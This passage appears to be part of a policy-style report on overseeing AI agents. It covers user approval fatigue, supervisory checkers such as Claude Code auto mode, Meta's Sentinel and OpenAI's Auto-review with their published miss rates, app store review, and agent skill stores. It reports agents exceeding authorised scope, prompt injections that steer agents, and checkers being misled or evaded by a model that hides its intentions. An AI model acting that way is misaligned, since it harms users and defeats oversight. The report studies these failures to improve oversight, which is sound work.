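The consequence design would have considerable drawbacks in everyday use. Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and the rates in the table still apply. With short descriptions, she would approve about three dangerous requests, refuse about 80 harmless ones and spend four and a half hours deciding. With the consequence design, she would approve about one dangerous request, but refuse about 140 harmless ones and spend more than nine hours. She would also be unlikely to stay as alert as the volunteers, for whom every other request was malicious.

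Li and colleagues found that warnings also helped, but only to a limited extent. The share of people who noticed something wrong was 8.6% with the opening disclaimer, 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted them. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact gains are doubtful. The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised detection from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% when the travel agent had inflated a price. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

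Showing more of the agent's work can also make users overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Another limitation of the better designs is that software must find the danger first. Li's alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and Hossain's prompt relied on a monitor that traced where the data in each file had come from. When Hossain and colleagues let that monitor block actions by itself, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 malicious test runs, down from 52. If software can identify the danger this well, letting it block the action usually makes more sense than having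 it write a clearer question. Asking the user is more useful when the software can't reliably classify the action and she has information it lacks, such as whether she meant the auditor to have the full invoices.

### Decisions users can still make well

People are fairly good at noticing when a visible result differs from what they asked for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily spotted faulty work when a test visibly failed, but often missed hidden defects while feeling confident. In Tang's study, 70% of people working alone dealt with an extra item that a website had slipped into their shopping cart, and everyone overseeing the agent avoided it.

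A final check works only if users see the result itself. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. The check also works best when the user can still undo any errors she finds. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. This suits document edits, but it can't reverse a payment or recall an email.

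Users are also the best judges of what they want. Tang's participants were happy to delegate form-filling but wanted to choose between products and control their own spending. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people use such choices when offered them. Asking users a few questions about their goals and limits would therefore make better use of their judgment than asking them for a long series of technical approvals.

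The car owner can set the lowest price she will accept, decide when a buyer may visit, and correct an advertisement that calls the car accident-free. Asking her to approve the add-on's price estimate or the buyer's request for the registration document would record her consent but do little to protect her.

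## Tests of software that supervises an agent

Several companies now use a supervisory agent to make the technical decisions that users tend to approve without understanding. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, which cover auto mode in Claude Code. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. Meta's Sentinel does a similar job in Muse, for a much less technical audience.

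### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. Whenever the agent opens a file, fetches a web page or gets a result from another program, a scanner looks for text that resembles a prompt injection. If the scanner finds any, the agent still receives the text, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

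The second check comes just before the agent acts. Auto mode skips it for reading and searching files, which can't change anything, and for edits inside a project folder, which programmers can usually undo. It also keeps narrow permissions that the user has set, such as letting the agent run a program that tidies code, but suspends permissions broad enough to allow almost any command. A language model checks everything else, including web requests and the use of outside services.

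The checker first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes goes ahead immediately. If an action fails, the checker reasons through the same information before deciding. If it still blocks the action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user.

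The checker sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the checker to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something similar. It also removes the files and web pages that the agent has read, since hostile instructions usually arrive that way. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send a file of passwords to a stranger, the checker can see that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention, even though it can't see the page.

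Anthropic also tried showing the checker everything, but the checker then did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. Showing it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. With the chosen design, the checker can't determine whether an agent about to cancel a job called "abc123" looked up that name or invented it. Anthropic has since given the checker some extra facts, such as whether the place the agent is trying to send code is public or private.

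### Sentinel and Auto-review

Each Muse user has a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent runs in an isolated compartment of that computer, while Sentinel and the user's passwords stay outside the compartment. Muse can reach the internet only through Sentinel, and it can't override Sentinel's decisions. Other models examine the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, partly to detect prompt injection.

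When Muse tries to send something out, Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises it, according to SiliconANGLE. It can then allow the action, block it or ask the user. Axios reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. For example, the car owner might let Muse send messages through one marketplace until Friday. An email with her registration document attached would not fit that policy, so Sentinel should block it or ask her. A marketplace message containing her home address might fit, depending on how closely Sentinel checks the content.

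OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, supervises its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and edit certain folders but can't use the network. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or refuses the request and gives a reason. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, if the request is refused, Codex is also told to find a materially safer route or ask the user.

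Most actions never reach Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

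### Published error rates

Anthropic tested its checker on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out.

| | False alarms in ordinary work (10,000 actions) | Misses among real overeager actions (52) | Misses among synthetic data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
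| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the fast filter has stopped. It releases about 95% of the harmless ones but also about 11% of the dangerous overeager ones, so the miss rate rises.

The 17% miss rate is more informative because it comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the sample leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action by hand, but the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people are that careful.

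Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in OpenAI's tests. The second figure covers only three kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to matter. They give no sample sizes. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. That is good evidence that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but users approve nearly everything, so their approval doesn't show that the requests were safe.

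Sheasha predicts that mistakes will be much less frequent and less damaging with Muse's safety systems, but reports no measurement, so the prediction can't be used to compare Sentinel with the other two.

### Why most blocks can be false alarms

Even a very low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks, because harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. At a miss rate of 17%, auto mode blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous actions. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400, so only about one block in six is correct.

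This proportion depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Correct blocks | Misses | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

If every block led to a question, the user would soon learn that most of the questions were pointless, and approval fatigue would return. Auto mode mostly avoids this by sending the block back to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to another attempt instead of an interruption. The slower check also reduces the number of false alarms. The fast filter alone would produce about 8,500 of them across the 100,000 actions in the main example, though it would also catch ten more dangerous actions.

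The same arithmetic makes block counts hard to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful there. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if every session consisted of 26 harmless actions.

Misses are rare for one person but add up across many. If an agent takes 100 actions a day, 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, and its supervisor misses about 17% of the dangerous ones, a miss happens about every two months. A million such agents would have 17,000 misses a day. Some of those would do no lasting damage, but a provider with millions of users should expect its supervisory agent to let through a harmful action every day.

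### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how much harm each one did and how explicitly the user had asked for that harm. Serious harm, on the scale of deleting records from a company's live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

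An advantage of this comparison is that the agents were doing real work. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how risky their projects were. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the flagging system picked up more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared.

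Anthropic also arranged two tests by outside companies. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore didn't come only from memorising examples.

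Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode contributed little to Claude's result, because attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a supervisory agent. The OpenAI figures are better evidence that supervision helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access, so Auto-review and the sandbox together cut the success rate by more than two thirds.

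The testers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, and attackers who could practise against auto mode itself might do better. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

### Deciding what the user authorised

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other cases, the checker treated one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the checker's instructions but found no version whose improvements outweighed its drawbacks.

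The car owner would create the same difficulty if she told her agent to send the buyer whatever he needs. A checker can easily recognise that a registration document is sensitive, but it is much harder to tell whether she meant to include it, and she may never have thought about it.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, university researchers Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The key allowed only the user's own, but the agent proposed deleting somebody else's and the permission checker approved.

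The checkers missed most of these out-of-scope actions: 13 of 24 in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions, and Yang and colleagues found no significant evidence that the checkers could distinguish the two kinds of action.

However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human with the same information might have approved many of them too. Yang and colleagues therefore added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions.

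| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code checker was also inconsistent. In three rounds with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, which is why the table starts at 67% (16 of 24) and not 54% (13 of 24).

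Stating the rules reduced both missed actions and false alarms, but using a stronger model as the checker did not. In Codex and Qwen Code, more capable checkers from the same companies missed at least as many actions. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Switching to the stronger model also raised false alarms on another set of tasks from 23 to 134 out of 224. Stating the rules also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 repeat runs.

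These gains are close to a best case, because the researchers derived the rules from the answer key. An end user would have to know what could go wrong before writing a rule against it. The non-programmers in Yan's study mostly avoided the problem by choosing "ask". A provider could write some of the rules for her in a default policy. "Never send identity documents to a buyer" would suit most people selling a car, and the few it doesn't suit could request a different rule.

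Providers still leave many serious decisions to the user. Meta recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions before its Muse Wonder models take them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes much more sense for an engineer who understands the system than for the car owner.

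Yang and colleagues also ran banking and workplace-messaging tasks, which are closer to what a personal agent does. In these tasks, Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of authorised actions, Qwen Code's about 13% and Codex's 0.7%. Claude Code's rate is 30 times the false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its own employees' work. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the checker and had planted prompt injections in the tasks. But the difference suggests that a checker tuned on programming could interrupt other kinds of work far more often.

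### Whether a provider can supervise its own agent

Anthropic makes both Claude Code and its checker, and Meta makes both Muse and Sentinel. This gives each company a reason to accept too many misses, because a false alarm annoys a customer straight away, while a miss may never be noticed. Anthropic's second stage reduces false alarms but adds misses. That was probably reasonable, since the fast filter alone would have made auto mode very tiresome to use, but Anthropic, which sells the product, decided how much extra risk its customers should take.

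Trębacz and colleagues defend using a separate reviewer by arguing that the main agent, whose job is to finish the task, is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Giving the decision to another agent with a narrower job removes that pressure, but it does not address the company's commercial interests, which affect both agents.

The providers have been fairly open about weaknesses. Anthropic published the 17% miss rate, and Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, partly because it doesn't monitor what happens inside the sandbox. Providers can also repair faults quickly, as Anthropic did after Apollo's test.

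Independent testing is still necessary because the choice of test cases greatly affects the results. Auto mode missed between 5.7% and 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's own published tests and 54% in the first round by Yang and colleagues. Both results are correct. Anthropic's cases included many that were clearly dangerous, while those of Yang and colleagues mostly depended on permissions that nobody had spelled out. A customer who saw only Anthropic's figures would have little idea how badly auto mode can do when permissions are unstated.

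### Shared blind spots

A supervisory agent may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, especially if they run on the same model. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen Code, it used one model for both jobs, but Codex, which used two different OpenAI models, missed a larger share of out-of-scope actions. The researchers also gave nine models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, the same 227 actions to judge. The models missed between 29% and 87% of out-of-scope actions, and the best setting overall, which missed 29%, also blocked 30% of authorised actions. Switching to another company's model would not have solved the main problem, because no model can reliably apply a rule it has never seen.

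Using a second company's model as the checker might help more with ordinary errors of reasoning, though the evidence is mixed. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared models that reviewed their own programs. Self-review helped Claude Opus 4.7 little and GPT-5.5 more, perhaps because Claude had already done more checking while it wrote. The experiment tested the programs for correctness but not for safety. Combining models from different companies is at least practical, since *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its checker.

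Fixed rules avoid some shared blind spots because they don't depend on a model's judgement. Microsoft describes a system that labels data by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is, then enforces rules based on those labels. For example, untrusted data can never influence a consequential action. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks the source of each piece of data as it runs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, cites CaMeL and advises developers not to rely on detection alone. Anthropic similarly points out that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and puts much of its effort into limiting what its agents can reach.

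Strict limits can also stop an agent from being useful. The Forum describes three abilities that are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and communication with the outside world. One proposal is never to let an agent have all three, and Meta has published a related guideline, the Agents Rule of Two. But an agent that sells a car has to hold the owner's details, read messages from strangers and reply to them. Its provider will probably have to combine some fixed limits with the less certain judgement of a supervisory agent.

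Both would miss some harms, including the sale of a car at the low price a dealer's add-on suggested. A checker would need the car's value to detect the problem.

### What outsiders can examine

A user who can't judge an agent's actions also can't judge the software that supervises it. Even professionals can lack the information they need to do so. Two weeks after Muse launched, *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reported that company security teams had no central view of what Muse could access.

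Outside experts can do some of this testing for the user, most easily with coding agents. OpenAI has made Auto-review's code public, and Yang and colleagues recorded the decisions of all three checkers by placing their own software between each agent and its checker. Outsiders probably can't do the same with Muse and Sentinel, which run on Meta's computers. Meta offers up to $300,000 to people who report security faults, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. These rewards give experts a good reason to look for faults, but the resulting reports can't establish a miss rate without a count of failed attempts.

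Software may make independent audits cheaper. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) used a model to check after each run whether an agent had exceeded its authority. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's answers, and the two matched on 97. Real cases would be harder to judge, because the agents in that test had an assigned scope and many users never state one.

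An auditor would also need access to the records. Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key only she holds, so that not even Meta can read them. This would improve her privacy, but nobody could investigate a suspicious sale without her permission.

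## Measurements of app store review

Supervisory agents are too new to have much of an independent track record, but Apple has reviewed phone apps since 2008. Researchers have had time to measure what app store review misses, by looking for harmful software on people's devices and by submitting rule-breaking software themselves.

### How Apple and Google review an app

A developer needs an account to submit an app, and the store can refuse one. Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025, according to *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (Apple, 2026). Software scans each submitted app, and human reviewers use the results to decide where to look closely. Apple's tools search for malicious patterns, compare the app with others and flag suspicious changes in updates. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes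 and uses generative AI to help its reviewers find complex malicious patterns.

Both companies keep checking apps after they are published. Apple reviews updates, and it rejected nearly 800,000 of them in 2025. Google rechecks published apps, and its Play Protect software scans the apps on people's phones, including those from outside its store. If either company finds a violation, it can remove the app and close the developer's account. The developer can usually fix the fault and resubmit, or appeal. Apple sends appeals to its App Review Board, and Google accepts them through the website where developers manage their apps.

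An app can also change without an update. Many apps load text, prices and web pages from the developer's server each time they run, so the developer can alter what users see without changing the approved code.

### What the published counts show

Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. It cited more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and over 371,000 for being spam, copying other apps or misleading users. Another 22,000 contained hidden or undocumented features.

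Review evidently stops a great deal, but these figures don't give a miss rate, because Apple can count only the bad apps it approved and later found. If it rejected 2 million bad submissions, it missed about 1% if it approved another 20,000 bad ones, and 20% if it approved another 500,000. The rejections also probably include some harmless submissions, and may include the same app several times before its developer gets it right.

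Google's counts have fallen, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* shows.

| Year | Apps Google blocked | Developer accounts Google banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 |

Google attributes the drop in blocked apps to its defences, which it says now deter people from trying to publish bad apps, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. That may be right, but the count would also fall if Google were missing more bad apps.

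Removals are even harder to interpret. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, examined records of 870,514 apps, 56% of which had disappeared from the store between two observations. The records don't show why, so a small game that its developer lost interest in and withdrew looks the same as an app that Google took down for flooding users with advertisements. A spam app that Google hasn't caught yet also looks like any legitimate app.

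An app's removal from a store is weak evidence that it broke the rules. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) used a model to find apps whose content didn't match their age rating. Nine months later, 34.5% of the apps the model had flagged were gone from Google Play, compared with 29.1% of those it had classified as correctly rated. The study also found mismatches among apps that had passed an extra manual check for suitability for children.

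One of Apple's counts shows a weakness in approving an app only once. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that developers had altered to commit fraud after Apple approved them as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzles or calculators. Apple doesn't report how long these apps stayed in the store or how much money their users lost. But it removed more than twice as many of these apps as it rejected submissions for hidden features, so it clearly relies heavily on checks after approval.

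### Unwanted apps from inside and outside the store

App stores may miss many unwanted apps and still be safer than other sources. The best comparison comes from *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), which used records from a security company's software on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The records showed which apps were on each device and usually which program had installed them. Kotzias and colleagues counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it, which included both serious malware and less harmful nuisances such as aggressive advertising. Over the four months, 18.3% of devices encountered at least one unwanted app.

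| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of its app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Android's package installer (mostly manual installs) | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browser | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

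Google Play was the largest source of unwanted apps because nearly everyone uses it, but it was also among the safest. About one in 170 of its app files was unwanted, compared with one in 31 from other stores and one in 26 from web browsers.

The last column counts each file once, however many people installed it. The two columns before it allow a rough comparison of risk per install, which matters more to users. Per install, other stores were about 2.4 times as risky as Google Play, and manual installs were nearly 20 times as risky. A fairly small number of unwanted apps must therefore account for many of the manual installs.

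Google's review does not account for all of this difference. People who install apps by hand may be looking for pirated games or for tools that antivirus products flag, and developers whose apps Google rejects may offer them elsewhere. The sample consisted of one security company's customers, few of them in China. Kotzias and colleagues had antivirus results for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true rates were probably higher for every source.

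Installs from phone makers' and carriers' software were about as risky as manual installs. Kotzias and colleagues think this is most likely because these companies were paid to install other companies' apps. An intermediary can therefore make things worse if it earns money from each install and loses little when the app is bad.

The share of unwanted files varied widely among other stores. It was 0.7% in Amazon's store, almost as low as in Google's, but 11.7% in Huawei's. A phone owner choosing between two unfamiliar stores could not easily have known this.

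Some developers distribute only part of a product through an app store. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a comparison of parental control apps, describes two products whose app for parents was on Google Play while the app for the child's phone was available only from the vendor's website. Google's review therefore didn't cover the app that did the monitoring. Play Protect can partly fill this gap because it runs on the phone. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, though Google doesn't say how many it missed. A related feature blocked 266 million risky installation attempts.

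### Harmful extensions in Chrome's store

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a web browser. They resemble agent add-ons more closely than phone apps do, because many can read and change the pages their users visit. Google's engineers check extensions before listing them in the Chrome Web Store.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) collects records of extensions that Google removed between July 2020 and May 2023, including 10,426 for malware and 15,404 for breaking its policies. The malware extensions had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update, and one had been there for eight and a half years. They had 280 million users in total, counting a person once for each of these extensions they had.

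Users' ratings did not help identify malicious extensions. About half had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for harmless extensions. This fits the theory of credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after using them.

Google replied that less than 1% of extensions contain malware, according to Techzine's *Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store*. The store had about 124,000 extensions in early 2023, so 1% would be more than 1,200. Google's figure also can't include malware that it hasn't found.

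Hsu and colleagues found signs that Google was not learning enough from its own decisions. Nine screenshot extensions contained the same script. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in that time. Checking for copies after the first removal could have caught the others weeks earlier.

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) came closest to measuring a miss rate in *Did I Vet You Before?* They gathered 366,617 extensions over four years, along with Google's reasons for any removals, and searched for extensions that behaved almost exactly like banned ones. They estimate that Google's store failed to detect 17% of these, and 17,021 were still available. Some may have been legitimate, because a harmless extension can share code with a malicious copy. Many of the banned extensions were repetitive wallpaper products,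 so 17% isn't a miss rate for malware. But near-copies of banned software ought to be among the easiest software for a store to catch, and Google's miss rate for new kinds of harm could be much higher.

Half of the malicious extensions lasted at least 282 days before Google removed them. Of all the extensions Google removed, only 13% were removed within a month. Moreno and colleagues also checked the extensions Google had labelled as malware against VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them and detected only about 1%. Google was finding threats that the antivirus industry had missed, which supports the case for store review. This also suggests that counts of harmful software based on antivirus results, like those for Android phones, could be far too low.

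More recent work suggests the problem has continued. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) found Chrome's review stricter than Firefox's, but Chrome still approved an extension with a hidden function. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes attackers disguising malicious extensions as AI tools to take advantage of their popularity.

### Voice-assistant skills that broke the rules

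Submitting software with a known fault is the most direct way to measure a miss rate. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted 234 skills, which are add-ons for voice assistants, to Amazon's Alexa and 381 to Google Assistant between April 2019 and July 2020. Each broke one of 55 rules, for example by advertising tobacco or asking children for their names.

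| | Submitted | Eventually approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Researchers submitted 234 rule-breaking Alexa skills to Amazon, which approved 193 (82%) on the first attempt and the other 41 after the researchers revised and resubmitted them. Some violations were minor and few resembled serious malware, so the results measure how well Amazon's review caught rule-breaking in general. The researchers removed the offending content once a skill was approved, and Amazon said it had since added further checks.

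Reviewers usually tried fewer than three spoken exchanges with each skill. Both companies sometimes rejected a skill and then approved it unchanged. Amazon relied heavily on a form in which developers described their own skills, and tended to approve a skill if its developer declared no violations. In one case, reviewers typed full names into a children's skill that wasn't allowed to collect them, and then approved it.

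Even more careful reviewers could not have inspected a skill's code, because it runs on the developer's server. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers could also change the code after approval without another review. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) describes how this design had made certifying skills seem intractable.

Many skills already available to users also broke the rules. In *SkillDetective*, Young, Liao and colleagues built software that conversed with 54,055 Alexa skills and found violations in 6,079 (11%), compared with only 3% of 5,583 Google skills. Google's stricter review may explain some of the difference. Both figures are probably too low, because the software could only detect violations that came up in conversation.

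### Safety, commissions and rivals

The companies that run app stores argue that users want someone else to handle these risks. CCIA, a trade association for technology firms, applies this argument to AI in its *Response to Call for Input* to British regulators. It says some risks are "beyond the practical scope for many individual users to understand", and that companies with a long-term interest in a platform's integrity can manage them better. CCIA also cites survey research in which consumers generally wanted store operators to remove malicious apps.

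In the same submission, CCIA opposes making intermediaries liable when others misuse AI tools, because intermediaries might block legitimate activity to protect themselves. That is a real drawback, but without liability, a store's main reason to review carefully is its reputation, so users have little protection against harms they don't notice.

Critics argue that review also protects the stores' income. Apple and Google have charged developers commissions of up to 30%, and a company that controls which apps people can install can keep out stores that would charge less. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued both companies over these practices. Courthouse News reported that Apple's head of app review, Trystan Kosmynka, defended the process at trial as the best way to guarantee a safe and trusted store.

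The *Epic v Apple order* (2021) accepts that Apple's services have value and that most developers were satisfied, but also that developers found the review guidelines unclear and inconsistently applied, partly because Apple had only 500 human reviewers for a huge number of apps. Apple had been slow to hire more reviewers or to adopt automated tools that could improve speed and accuracy. If it still had 500 reviewers in 2025, each would have had to review about 70 submissions per working day, in less than seven minutes each.

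The judge also found that Apple had not shown that its commission was measurably related to the services it provided, and that a rival store could compete by setting a higher standard of review. She still accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple's control over distribution and let the restrictions stand. She saw some value in human review, particularly against apps that deceive people, which automated scans have more trouble recognising.

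Google did worse in court, where the jury in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* found that it had unlawfully acquired or maintained monopoly power over the distribution of Android apps. The verdict doesn't show that Google's app review was ineffective, because a company can run a useful safety check and also use its position to exclude competitors.

The Android measurements partly support both sides. Other stores were riskier than Google's on average, so admitting every store would probably expose users to more bad apps. But Amazon's store was nearly as safe as Google's, so banning all rivals would exclude some that review apps well. Letting independent auditors decide which stores to admit, similar to the rule Zhang and Xu propose for agents, could address both problems.

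### Which parts of review would work for agents

Store review works best when the evidence is in the submission. Scanners can recognise known malware, copies of banned software and requests for access that an app doesn't need, and a person can often spot a fake banking app or a misleading description. These checks would all be useful for agents and their add-ons. For example, a store could reject a car-pricing add-on that asks to read the owner's email, or one whose author it has already banned under another name.

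Review does much worse when the harm appears later or depends on the user. The apps that turned fraudulent after approval and the voice skills that ran on developers' servers both posed this problem. Agents pose it too, even when their developers are honest, because their behaviour varies with each task.

Testing more tasks would help, but finding rare harms takes many tests. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of 1,000. A reviewer who tries three tasks, the most that many voice-skill reviewers tried, has a 0.3% chance of seeing the problem. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to try about 3,000. Software could run that many, but the result would apply only to similar tasks and to the version of the agent tested. An attack written for one particular user can easily involve a different kind of task and a different version.

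A store's ability to act after approval may be more valuable for agents than the approval itself. Chrome can now disable an extension on people's computers once Google labels it malware, so users don't have to know about or understand the problem. A store that could do the same with agent add-ons would limit the damage from each mistaken approval, as long as it found the mistake within days rather than the nine months or more typical for malicious extensions. Faster detection would probably require reports of what add-ons do on users' accounts, which raises privacy problems that scanning a file does not.

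None of this would help much with the car dealer's add-on that always returns low prices. A reviewer could find the fault by comparing its estimates with actual sale prices. But the stores' published accounts of their reviews focus on security, privacy and fraud, and describe no routine check of whether an app's advice is good.

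## Measurements of stores for agent add-ons

A phone's operating system limits what apps can do, which provides some protection if a store approves a bad one. Agent add-ons often run with no limits beyond those on the agent itself. Stores for skills, the best-studied kind of add-on, have existed only since late 2025, but researchers have already scanned several hundred thousand of their listings.

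### What installing an add-on does

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now accept them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with programs and data. The user installs it by copying the folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. When the agent starts, it reads the name and description of every installed skill. If a description seems to fit the current task, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, which may include running the programs. The agent normally sees only a program's output, so it may not notice anything else the program does.

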